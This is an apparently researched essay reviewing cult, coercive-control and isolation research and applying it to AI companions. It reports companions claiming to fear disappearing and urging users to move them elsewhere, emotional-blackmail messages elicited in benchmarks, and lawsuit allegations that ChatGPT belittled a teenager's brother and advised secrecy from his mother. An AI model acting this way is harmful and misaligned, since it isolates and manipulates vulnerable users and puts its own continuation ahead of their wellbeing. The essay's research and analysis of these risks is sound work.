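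Singer chaired an American Psychological Association task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. In May 1987 the board responsible for the task force declined to accept its report, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the subject, although opponents of the brainwashing theory often cite the decision as if the association had declared the theory false. According to Anthony and Robbins, the California Supreme Court appeared in 1988 to accept that Lifton and Schein had shown brainwashing to be real and highly effective, while a federal court in 1990 found their work more ambiguous.

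In *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen concludes from this literature that brainwashing as most people understand it either doesn't exist or has almost no effect, and that converts stay when a group gives them something of value. He argues that if cults kept their recruits, exponential growth would have made them dominant long ago. Some arithmetic supports him. One article in his collection mentions that Hassan's branch of the Unification Church aimed for one new recruit per member per month. If 100 members had met that target and lost nobody, they would have numbered 409,600 after a year. But Barker thinks it unlikely that the church ever had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s.

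The argument from growth rules out a technique that works on nearly everyone, but not one that works on a few people and holds them for decades. Gwern's claim that cults retain only a few per cent also combines figures with very different starting points. An estimate of just under 2% for Scientology, for example, comes from dividing 150,000 active members by the eight million people ever "exposed" to it, so it is a poor measure of how many committed members stay.

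### Zablocki and Kent on the members who stay

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought the dispute had focused on the wrong stage of membership. In articles from the late 1990s, he proposed that brainwashing, if it happens, is a way of keeping members and has little to do with recruiting them. In his account, a group works intensively on a committed few until they find the thought of leaving almost unbearable and will serve its aims without supervision. If so, the relevant evidence would be how hard members find it to leave, and the share of visitors who join would be irrelevant.

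A woman who has been in the Unification Church for ten years may have a husband Moon chose for her, children growing up in the movement, and no savings or career. She may also believe, as Barker says some members do, that evil spirits attack those who misbehave. All this can keep her from leaving even if no one locks her in. The hundreds of people who went home after one weekend in 1979 are not evidence about her situation, and Barker's figures for the rest stop after two years.

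But exit costs are high in many good lives too. A contented wife, for example, would lose a great deal by leaving her husband. To support Zablocki, a researcher would have to show that the group's own conduct had raised the cost, and that the cost was keeping in people who would otherwise leave. Anthony and Robbins complain that some ideas in this literature, including Zablocki's, cannot be tested, and they cite conditioning and addiction. Exit costs seem easier to test, since researchers can ask members what they would expect to lose and then see who leaves.

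Barker reports that a large majority of the first group of children born into the Unification Church have left it, which counts against a strong version of his account. These children probably had among the most to lose by leaving, because it could damage their relations with their parents and nearly everyone they grew up with. Perhaps the movement controlled its members less by then, or people who never chose a faith have less invested in it.

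Stephen Kent, a sociologist in Canada, defended the word "brainwashing" for a narrower set of cases, the programmes that Scientology and the Children of God ran for members whom leaders considered wayward. Former participants described a combination of confinement, hard work and forced confession. Low recruitment rates have no bearing on these programmes, because everyone in them had already joined. The programmes resemble the Chinese prisons far more than a weekend workshop does, so they aren't evidence that conversation and affection alone would be enough.

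Another view falls between irresistible control and free choice. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop in California under an assumed identity. She had expected brainwashing and did not find it, but the members still influenced her through ordinary-looking social pressure that she found subtle and powerful. The workshop figures are compatible with this view. The methods may have had some effect on many people, but they had a lasting effect on few.

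### Small percentages of large numbers

A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little time and effort. Suppose a church member approaches ten strangers a day for 300 days a year. At Levine's rate of one in 500, those 3,000 conversations bring in six people. At the rate of one in 2,500 derived from Barker's figures, about one person is still a member two years later. A movement grows slowly if it takes a year of unpaid work to gain one lasting member.

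That limit does not apply to software. A cautious estimate is that ten million American adults use chatbots for companionship. The table applies three rates from the research on cults to that number. Each rate is an assumption when applied to AI, because nobody has measured an equivalent.

| Assumed rate | What it measured in human groups | Result for ten million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | People approached in the street who were members two years later | 4,000 |
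| 0.2% | People approached who joined | 20,000 |
| 4% | Workshop guests who were full-time members two years later | 400,000 |

These figures are not forecasts. The Unification Church asked people to give up their jobs and homes, while using a companion app takes only some time and perhaps a subscription, so many more people might become attached to an app. But an attached user has given up much less than a full-time missionary, and may do nothing the app's owner wants beyond continuing to pay. The arithmetic does show that a typical user could be in very little danger even if the total number of people under strong influence exceeded the Western membership of the Unification Church at its height.

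### How people shape their own AI companions

If the sociologists' view holds for AI, most people who try a companion will lose interest. Only a minority who were looking for something should become strongly attached, and they should play a large part in shaping the relationship.

The surveys broadly fit the first prediction. Pew's figures imply that only about one chatbot user in twelve turned to chatbots for companionship, and in Verasight's poll a little under a quarter of those who had tried a companion app called themselves frequent users. That share is well above the 4% of workshop guests who stayed in the church, but frequent app use is a much smaller commitment. Both surveys measured use at a single time, so they can't show how many people became strongly attached or how long they stayed.

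The evidence on whether people sought the relationship is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that none of their 13 interviewees had set out to form a romance with an AI. They had started with job applications, work advice, or creative writing. Some said the companion started the romance by confessing its feelings or suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband". But about half spoke of past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, which many saw as a key reason the relationship worked for them. Like Barker's converts, they seem to have had needs that the relationship happened to meet.

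The third prediction has more support. People in the study by Lee and colleagues put a lot of work into their companions. They wrote instructions, kept records of the relationship in outside documents, and repeated agreed phrases to restore the companion's familiar manner after an update. One used the word "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off safety restrictions. Survey respondents rated themselves as the strongest influence on the relationship, ahead of the companion and the company.

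However, the survey by Lee and colleagues sampled people who had stayed. It recruited from committed communities and required a relationship of at least two months, which excluded anyone who tried a companion for an evening and got bored. The sample therefore has the opposite bias to one made up of angry former members. Barker avoided both problems by starting with everyone who came to a workshop.

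It is also not always clear who was influencing whom. In the interviews, one person's companion had written its own instructions, and another's had proposed many of the boundaries. Three people said their companion was the main organiser of the records that kept the relationship going. Some companions said they were afraid of disappearing, or seemed to panic, and urged their users to move them to another platform. One participant said a companion's influence led them to leave a religion. Users may sincerely feel in charge, as Barker's converts did, while the software supplies many of the ideas.

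Being able to shape how a companion behaves doesn't mean a user is able to give it up. Lee and colleagues found that updates and restrictions rarely led people to end these relationships. Users who spend months writing instructions and saving memories do so freely, but this work also gives them more to lose by leaving.

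## The view that control rests on threat and confinement

On another view of control, kindness and argument may draw people in, but lasting power over them requires somebody who can punish disobedience. This view comes mainly from research on abusive partners and prisoners of war. It would be enough to explain why so few people stayed after the workshops Barker studied, since nobody there could punish guests for leaving. If the view is right, a chatbot should be a poor controller, because it can't hit or confine anyone.

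### Stark's crime against liberty

Researchers on domestic abuse used to count assaults, but Evan Stark argued that this misses most of what happens. In *Coercive Control* (2007), Stark treats the abuse as a "liberty crime" and compares it to hostage-taking, because the man mainly takes away the woman's freedom to run her own life. The man does this largely through rules about small things, including how she dresses, cooks, cleans and looks after her children. Stark's book calls this "the micro-regulation of everyday behaviors" (quoted in Veteran Feminists of America, *Evan Stark Obit*, 2024). Others had described the pattern before Stark, and *Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer, 2020) traces it back to work published in 1979.

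The parts of the pattern support one another. Suppose a husband requires his wife to be home by six. He rings the house at five past, so she can't break the rule unnoticed. She has no car and no money of her own, so it is hard for her to go far or leave for good. She no longer sees her sister, who might have told her that the rule was absurd or offered her a bed. And she believes he will hurt her if she is late, because he has done it before. Without the phone call she could ignore the rule, and with money and her sister's help she could escape the punishment. Together, these controls mean he may hardly ever need to hit her, so a researcher who counted only assaults would find little wrong.

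In this account, affection only disguises control. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI assistants respond to women who describe coercive control, points out that a man who demands his partner's location seldom calls it control and instead says he loves her or worries about her. Earlier research on sexism suggests that such protective language makes a restriction harder to recognise.

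### Biderman's chart of coercion

An earlier version of the same idea appears in research on prisoners. Albert Biderman, a social scientist with the US Air Force, studied captured airmen who had made false confessions in the Korean War. In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions* (1957), he sorted the interrogators' methods into eight types: isolation, control of everything the prisoner perceived, exhaustion, threats, occasional indulgences, displays of total power, degradation and the enforcement of trivial demands.

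UC Davis' *Military Training Materials* reproduces the chart's stated purposes for these methods. An interrogator who takes cooperation for granted suggests that resistance is futile. Degradation makes holding out more damaging to a man's self-esteem than giving in. Trivial demands, such as minute rules and forced writing, develop a habit of compliance. These methods were meant to produce obedience rather than belief. Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman* summarises his finding that the prisoners told their interrogators whatever they wanted to hear to make the treatment stop.

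Several of the five techniques appear in the chart, but with a different explanation. Obeying trivial orders resembles incremental commitment, but the prisoner obeys the first order because refusing is dangerous. A cigarette from an interrogator resembles love bombing, but it means so much to the prisoner only because the interrogator also controls the food and heating. If this is right, copying the kindness or the small steps without that power over the person should achieve much less.

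The chart is weak evidence for that conclusion, though. It records Biderman's own judgement of what each method did, and he had no group of prisoners who had experienced only the psychological methods. Interrogators could also keep a man freezing or awake for days, so we can't tell from the confessions how effective talk and petty rules would have been by themselves.

### Demand, threat, surveillance and punishment

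Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt (2005) made the idea measurable in *Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence*. They define coercion as a credible threat of a negative consequence for not complying, as distinct from force, which leaves no choice. A man who carries his wife back into the house uses force. Threatening to burn her passport if she goes out is coercion, because she can still choose to go and face the consequence.

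Their model has a sequence. One partner makes a demand and threatens a punishment for refusing. The threat works only if the other partner thinks he is able and willing to carry it out, which is why past violence matters so much. He then has to find out whether she obeyed, or at least seem to know. If she did not, he may deliver the punishment, which makes his next threat more credible. A simplified way to put this is that she has reason to obey when

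$$c < p \times s$$

where *c* is what obeying costs her, *p* is the chance that he finds out and punishes her, and *s* is how bad the punishment would be. Surveillance raises *p*. Poverty and isolation can raise *s*, because a woman with savings and friends recovers more easily from losing her home. The formula is too tidy for real relationships. Dutton and colleagues cite work by the sociologist Linda Molm that predicts more resistance, as well as more compliance, when one side has greater power to punish.

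The model also has a preparatory stage, in which the controlling partner wears down resistance, creates a sense of debt and encourages attachment. Dutton and colleagues therefore place warmth before the coercion, where it helps make a later threat effective.

To build their questionnaire, they interviewed 18 people who had recently been in violent relationships, some as victims and some as perpetrators, along with professionals who worked with such couples. The finished questionnaire covers 48 possible demands, 31 threats and 13 kinds of surveillance. Some threats involve violence, but others are to leave, commit suicide, reveal private information or make the partner lose a job. The last surveillance item describes a partner who never checked but acted as if he knew.

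Dutton and colleagues then surveyed 757 adults around Washington and Boston, recruited from places ranging from a domestic violence court to a fast-food restaurant. People who reported more threats also reported more demands and more surveillance, as the model predicts. They also had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. This link remained after the researchers controlled for physical, sexual and psychological abuse, but a similar link with depression disappeared.

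These results show that threats, demands and surveillance tend to occur together. They can't show that threats matter more than affection, because none of the questionnaire's scales measured affection. The scales can also pick up ordinary conflict. A wife who says she will leave unless her husband stops drinking has made a demand and a threat, and the questionnaire lists both. Dutton and colleagues asked their advisers how to tell coercive control from everyday control. Stark's emphasis on a pattern that covers most of a person's life partly answers this, since one ultimatum about drinking leaves the husband free in everything else.

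In their definition, Dutton and colleagues count withholding a meaningful reward as a punishment, which matters a great deal for AI. Their choice seems reasonable, because a husband who stops speaking to his wife for a week whenever she visits her mother can control her without touching her. But it makes this view less distinct from its rivals. If someone wins a person over with affection and then makes it conditional, the love bombing has made it possible to punish that person by withholding affection.

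### The offence in England and Wales

Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, a person commits the offence by repeatedly or continuously controlling or coercing someone to whom he is personally connected, if the behaviour has a serious effect on her and he knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if she fears violence on at least two occasions, or if she suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially harms her usual daily activities. The prosecution therefore doesn't have to prove violence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A defendant who reasonably believed he was acting in her best interests has a defence, unless he made her fear violence.

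The section does not define "controlling" or "coercive". Procedures Online's *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship* describes controlling behaviour as making a person subordinate, isolating her, exploiting her resources and regulating her daily life. It describes coercive behaviour as assault, threats, humiliation and intimidation that harm, punish or frighten. It also calls the conduct "purposeful", but someone who never set out to dominate his partner can still be guilty of the offence if a reasonable person would have seen the effect.

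The *Serious Crime Act 2015* at first covered former partners and relatives only if they lived with the victim. Since 5 April 2023, it has covered both groups wherever they live (Odysseos, 2023, *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*). The change fits the theory, because a man can go on threatening a woman after she has moved out.

A chatbot is not a person in law, so it can't commit the offence, and the company behind it is hard to describe as its customer's partner or relative. But the way the offence treats intention would suit AI quite well. It depends on what the behaviour did and whether anyone should have foreseen it, and people can judge both for a product even if nobody planned the harm.

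### Links with post-traumatic stress and depression

People who have lived under coercive control report more symptoms of trauma and depression than others do. *The Trauma and Mental Health Impacts of Coercive Control* (Lohmann, Cowlishaw and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 45 studies and found that coercive control had a correlation of 0.32 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.27 with depression, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. These moderate correlations statistically account for about 10% of the variation in PTSD symptoms and 7% of the variation in depression.

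Lohmann and colleagues expected coercive control to be more strongly linked to these symptoms than psychological abuse in general, which includes insults and belittling, but it was not. The correlations for psychological abuse were 0.34 and 0.33. Stark's supporters can reply, as Lohmann and colleagues themselves suggest, that questionnaires record separate acts and miss what it is like to live with a constant threat. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the pooled figures do little to support the claim that control is a distinct and worse kind of abuse.

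Dokkedahl, Kirubakaran and colleagues (2022), in *The psychological subtype of intimate partner violence*, found a much stronger link with PTSD. For women, they reported effect sizes of 1.23 standard deviations for PTSD and 0.51 for depression. The correlations found by Lohmann and colleagues convert to roughly 0.68 and 0.56 in the same unit, so the two reviews are close on depression but far apart on PTSD. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Dokkedahl and colleagues put "dominance and isolation" in a separate category, with an effect size of 0.83 for PTSD, while Lohmann and colleagues counted it as coercive control. The figure of 1.23 also comes from only seven studies, and Dokkedahl and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low.

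A single study from Nepal, *Mental health outcomes and intimate partner violence among Nepalese women*, supports Stark more directly. It matched women who had suffered violence with similar women who had not. When physical, sexual or emotional violence came with controlling behaviour, the risk of depressive symptoms was 4.7 to 7 times as high. Of the three kinds of violence on their own, only emotional violence was clearly linked to these symptoms, with a risk 2.4 times as high. The controlling behaviour seems to matter, although controlling men may also have been more violent.

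Most of this research measured abuse and symptoms at the same time, so it can't prove that one caused the other. It also measured suffering rather than obedience, and a partner can traumatise someone who still defies him every day. The studies give good reason to take coercive control seriously as a harm, but they don't show how much of a controller's power comes from threats.

### What follows for an AI

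Researchers have used Stark's work to study AI, but in the cases described here the controller is human. *Same violence, different answer* examines the advice AI assistants give to women. Tan and colleagues, whose benchmark concerns human manipulators, combined Stark's ideas with the theory of social power that Dutton and colleagues used. What follows treats the AI itself as the controlling partner, which is an inference from research on couples.

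On this view, an AI companion seems at first to pose little risk of coercive control. A chatbot cannot strike its user, starve her or keep her in a room, which rules out the methods that made the prisoners' situation so desperate. It is also poorly equipped to monitor her. Unless she has connected it to her phone or email, its only information about her is what she types, and she can lie. It may have no demand to enforce except that she keep talking.

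Most importantly, the user can close the app, which limits any threat that depends on her staying. Suppose a companion threatens to turn cold unless she cancels dinner with a friend. If the coldness would be worse for her than losing the companion, she can leave, so the threat can never hurt her more than leaving would. Leaving would hurt very little if she downloaded the app last week, but it could hurt a great deal if she has talked to the same companion every night for two years. This limit doesn't apply to threats that the AI, or whoever controls it, could carry out after she has left.

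The table sets out what an AI could withhold or threaten, with the nearest threat from the questionnaire by Dutton and colleagues.

| What the AI could use | Nearest threat between partners | Would closing the app end it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its affection | Leaving the relationship | Yes, but she loses the affection | Possible |
| Its own claimed suffering | Suicide or self-harm | Yes, though guilt may remain | Documented in users' reports |
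| The persona and shared memory | Destroying a belonging | Yes, but she may lose both | Loss documented, use as a threat possible |
| Her confidences | Telling others private information | No | Possible |
| Access to her accounts | Causing financial harm or the loss of a job | Only if she also cancels the access | Possible |

A companion mainly provides affection, so withdrawing it is the most obvious way to apply pressure. The withdrawal would count as coercion only if it depended on a demand, as it does with the husband who goes silent after each visit to his mother-in-law. The low but nonzero scores for emotional blackmail in the benchmark by Yue and colleagues suggest that models can write such messages when researchers push them to. Training on approval discourages this behavior, since most people give poor ratings to a companion that punishes them.

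There is better evidence that companions claim to suffer. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting the account, and reports that some companions responded by saying they were hurt or afraid. These reports document the messages, but the claim that the messages keep people from leaving is so far an allegation based on what users say about themselves. Guilt can also drive people away. The Replika user who worried about his companion's future had not spoken to her for about a day after the thought occurred to him, though he did not plan to stop for good.

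A product can make users feel responsible for it even if it is simple and they do not believe its suffering is real. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, had only a few pixels and no language, but they could make children feel responsible for them, and children were upset when their pets died of neglect. An AI companion can describe its pain in detail and mention things that only it and the user know, so an adult could plausibly feel even more responsible for it.

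The power to erase a persona and its memories belongs mainly to the company. Lee and colleagues found that users do lose companions in this way. But a company that shuts down a service on a fixed date demands nothing from its customers, so it isn't threatening them. It would come closer to coercion if it told people that their companion would forget them unless they paid more. Many subscriptions work on similar terms, though, and people don't usually call a photo service abusive for deleting pictures after a missed payment. The companion's case would be worse if the company had encouraged the attachment in order to charge for it.

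Secrets told to a companion are more worrying, because the user can't take them back by leaving. People tell companions about affairs, debts and illnesses, and the company, a thief or an agent that can send messages could use a stored conversation against them. Knox and colleagues largely set aside general privacy risks, so their catalogue of harms doesn't show whether any companion has threatened its user this way.

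The last row concerns AI agents, programs that can act for the user by sending emails, moving money or changing files. An agent with those powers could carry out several of the threats on the questionnaire's list, such as costing its user money, getting her into legal trouble or damaging her standing at work. The experiment by Tan and colleagues can't show how likely that is, because their agent had only simulated tools and no connection to the internet.

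A human controller could use the same access. Abusive partners already use phones and location services to track women, and according to *Same violence, different answer*, they need no special software once the victim trusts them. An assistant that can read a woman's messages and see her calendar would save an abusive partner much of the work of checking on her, and he could still carry out the threats himself.

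## Whether an AI can isolate a person from others

People can resist orders more easily when they have others to turn to. Suppose a group asks a member to hand over his savings. His brother may tell him the request is outrageous, a friend may lend him the rent, and a cousin may have a spare room. If he no longer speaks to any of them, he has to face the request alone, even though the group has given him no new reason to pay. Stark describes the same effect in abusive couples.

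Since a chatbot can't confine its user, it could isolate her only by affecting how she spends her time, what she thinks of the people she knows, or what she tells them.

### How groups separate members from other people

A residential workshop quickly cuts guests off from outsiders. While a guest is deciding whether to get more involved, she spends a weekend away from anyone who might ask an awkward question, and she can discuss her doubts only with recruiters and other guests who have heard the same lectures. Once she goes home she can ring a friend, which may help explain why most of Barker's guests never came back for the longer course.

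Residential groups can also fill a member's day. If prayers start at six and meetings end at eleven, she is never free when her old friends are. Some groups give members new names, so a school friend who uses the old one seems to be talking to somebody who no longer exists. Teaching members to suspect their families goes further, because it works even when members are at home with them. If a group has warned a member that her mother will try to hold her back, her mother's worry looks like proof that the group was right.

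A case from outside cults shows that isolation can be much less complete than this. On 17 and 18 August 2017, a jihadist cell from the Catalan town of Ripoll killed 16 people in Barcelona and Cambrils. The cell consisted of nine young men and an imam, Abdelbaki Es Satty, who had met them in 2015. In *Evidence of Psychological Manipulation in the Process of Violent Radicalization*, González, Moyano and colleagues (2022) searched a judge's order and a police report on the attacks for signs of 14 manipulation techniques. They defined isolation as distancing a member from his relationships, places and usual routines and immersing him in the life of the group.

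According to the documents, members shared housing, meals and trips. A witness said three of them had stopped playing football and going out with their old friends some years before the attacks. But isolation made up only about 5% of the items that González and colleagues coded, compared with 28% for keeping members busy with group activities. All the members had smartphones, and a witness had seen two at the local sports ground four days before the attacks. People in Ripoll thought the members were well integrated.

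These percentages count mentions in documents that investigators wrote afterwards, so they can't show which technique mattered most. The case suggests that a group can isolate its members without cutting off all contact. Members could keep seeing their neighbours because they discussed their plans only with each other. The cell included four pairs of brothers, so some family ties helped keep the secret. A chatbot user might likewise see people every day but discuss the most important thing in her life only with the chatbot.

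### Displacement and deliberate isolation

An AI could reduce a person's contact with others by taking up time or by giving help that she would otherwise get from them. Someone who talks to a companion every evening has less time for friends, and someone who gets all her advice from an assistant has less reason to call her father. Researchers call this displacement. It can happen without hostile messages or a plan to isolate anyone, and television can cause it too. Some companions add to it by coaxing users to keep talking, as Chen and Hiniker (2026) report in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a study of 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI.

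An AI could also disparage the user's friends and family, for example by telling her that her sister has never cared about her. Or it could encourage secrecy by advising her not to tell her sister what she has been going through. Both tactics make other people less useful to her even when she has plenty of time to see them, which is closer to what controlling groups and partners do.

Transcripts can reveal deliberate isolation but not displacement, because a chatbot that merely takes up time the user would have spent with other people may never send a message that looks wrong. To detect displacement, researchers have to measure how much people see of each other with and without the AI.

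### The trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less than at the start. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

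None of the randomly assigned voices or topics had a clear overall effect on how much people socialised. People who used a voice version were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose freely. Both results depend on an adjustment for time spent chatting, which makes them harder to interpret because the voice itself affected that time. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

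Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month than lighter users with similar starting scores. The chatting may have displaced time with friends. But participants chose how long to talk, so the heavier users may have chatted more because they were already becoming lonely.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a participant's flatmate moves out in the second week. She sees fewer people, feels lonelier and starts talking to ChatGPT in the evenings. In the data, heavy use appears to have made her lonely, although the flatmate's departure caused both the use and the loneliness. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to long daily sessions and others to short ones.

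A long-term study can show whether people became more isolated only if it measures their social contact at the start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person. The association was modest, at −0.14 to −0.17 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But the first survey didn't ask about time with other people, so the researchers can't tell whether it had fallen or had always been low. An earlier survey, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found that heavier users of companions had smaller social networks, but it couldn't show whether they had withdrawn from people or had turned to chatbots because they knew so few.

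### Later trials

Four later trials dealt with parts of this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that played word games instead of using a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a neutral AI with one that affirmed whatever users thought. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it.

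In the table, SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD is small.

| Trial | Size and length | Comparison | Loneliness or satisfaction | Contact with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness | No significant difference in social health or in reported effects on relationships |
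| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | No significant difference in a score combining loneliness and social ties (0.04 SD) | Included in the same score |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Affirming or neutral AI | Satisfaction with social life 5.51 or 5.70 out of 7, lower with affirming AI | No significant difference in time with others |
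| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people, two weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group | In-person interaction rose by 0.18 SD more in the 14-day group |

The null results are only partly reassuring. Fewer than 80 people finished in each group of Guingrich and Graziano's trial, so it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 SD. Kirk and colleagues had enough people to detect much smaller effects, but everyone in their main comparison used a chatbot, whether warm or cold, for five to ten minutes each weekday. They found that four weeks of warmth did not noticeably damage people's social lives, but the comparison can't show how chatting itself affected them.

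Ibrahim and colleagues found a possible first step towards withdrawal from other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the affirming AI about a personal problem were more likely to feel they had discussed it enough. They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort. Over three weeks in the longer trial, people with the affirming AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from those close to them. They still spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, though they enjoyed that time slightly less. It is unknown whether they would eventually have spent less time with others.

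The trial by Zhao and colleagues provides the best evidence that AI use displaces human contact. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages. During the two weeks, the 14-day group reported more social interactions a day and more support from others. Two weeks after the trial ended, those who answered a further survey were still less lonely than the comparison group. The abstract also states that time spent socialising rose significantly, but the overall difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened significantly as the days passed.

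These participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues, although 42% of the comments described little or no change. People who normally used AI for longer each day did not benefit more than lighter users. This fits better with the idea that an assistant removes small reasons to talk to someone than with the idea that it simply takes up time people would otherwise spend with others.

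The study's design could still explain part of the result. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and may have expected to become more sociable or tried to be. Those who gave it up for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 in the other group, and 86% of them finished the study, compared with 74% of the other group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar estimates. The effect seems real but small, and nobody has run the same test on people who have had an AI partner for two years.

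### Companions that relieve loneliness

In several experiments, AI companions made people less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The relief was temporary and about the same as from talking to a human stranger. It seemed to come from feeling heard, as Knox and colleagues also note in their list of possible benefits.

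A stranger is a low standard of comparison, since few people rely on strangers for support. In another experiment described in the 2026 review, texting a randomly chosen person daily reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot daily. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Relief from loneliness also doesn't rule out isolation, because loneliness can push people to seek company. A widower who feels better after an hour with an AI companion may stop going to his bridge club. His loneliness score would improve while he saw fewer people, and if the service closed he might have nobody to turn to. But the same hour might cheer him up enough to go out. Studies that measure only loneliness can't distinguish these cases, so measures of time and social contact are better evidence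 about isolation.

### Criticism of other people and encouragement of secrecy

There is much less research on whether chatbots turn users against their friends and families. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the text version of ChatGPT more often encouraged users to connect with other people. An automated classifier labeled about 23% of its messages to the average participant as reminders of the value of human connection, and about 15% as suggestions for social activities. In the voice versions, 3% to 4% of messages failed to suggest contacting another person when the user was in distress. These averages come from conversations of a few minutes, so they may not reflect what happens after months of long conversations with somebody in crisis.

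A chatbot that agrees with all of a user's complaints about her husband has also, in effect, taken her side against him. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the affirming AI did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This is mildly reassuring, but one conversation is a weak test of a process that might take months.

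The most serious examples are allegations in lawsuits. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Their complaint reproduces messages from his conversations with ChatGPT. After Adam wrote that he felt close only to the chatbot and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, while it had seen everything and was still there. If the parents present the exchange accurately, the chatbot made his brother seem less able to understand Adam than it was, without calling him unkind.

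The Raines also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to keep secrets from his family. According to the complaint, it told him it was wise, for the time being, not to open up to his mother about his pain. When he wrote about leaving a sign of his plans where his family might notice it and stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave it.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company argued that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

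Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his distance from his family as his depression worsened. According to their complaint, when he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, the chatbot replied that he did not owe anyone his presence just because of a date in the calendar. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims. It also pointed to changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

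By the end of 2025, neither case had gone to trial, so no court had tested either side's account. Complete chat logs could settle whether ChatGPT sent these messages and what came before and after them. It would be harder to show that the messages reduced the two men's contact with their families, because severely depressed people often withdraw from others anyway. Both sides could be partly right, since a chatbot might recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still occasionally advise someone against confiding in his mother.

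Encouraging privacy isn't always harmful. A teenager with a violent father may have good reason not to confide in him, and a counsellor would probably agree. But a good counsellor would then help her find another adult she could trust. A chatbot that advised against confiding in her father and offered only itself instead would leave her more isolated.

The only experimental evidence so far that AI use reduces contact with others concerns displacement, and most of it comes from one trial of people who used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The lawsuits allege that a chatbot belittled a relative's understanding and encouraged secrecy, but no trial has measured whether such messages make people see less of their families. A trial that tried to turn people against their relatives would be unethical, but researchers could compare donated chat logs with records of whom the same people called and met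 before and after such messages appeared.

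## Whether an AI's affection works like love bombing

People drift away from old friends more easily when someone new seems to like them better. In the 1970s, members of the Unification Church in the United States began to use the term "love bombing" for supplying newcomers with such friends, and the Children of God used it too. Critics later turned this insiders' slang into an accusation. In *Cults in Our Midst*, Margaret Singer described love bombing as a deceptive ploy, usually directed by a group's leaders, in which members flood a newcomer with flattery, touch and attention to her every remark.

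### How love bombing is supposed to work

Accounts of love bombing in groups and in couples describe much the same sequence. The early attention leaves the newcomer attached and feeling indebted. Later, the warmth starts to depend on what she does. By then she relies on it, so she works to get it back.

Galanti experienced the early part of this at her workshop in California, although she knew the technique by name and was watching for it. One morning a member told her she was among the most open people she had ever met. Galanti recognised this as love bombing but also thought it was true. When she mentioned that she liked dancing, the group urged her to choreograph a number for the talent show. She had about five minutes, and the result was silly by her own account, but at least a dozen people praised it and the praise still felt good.

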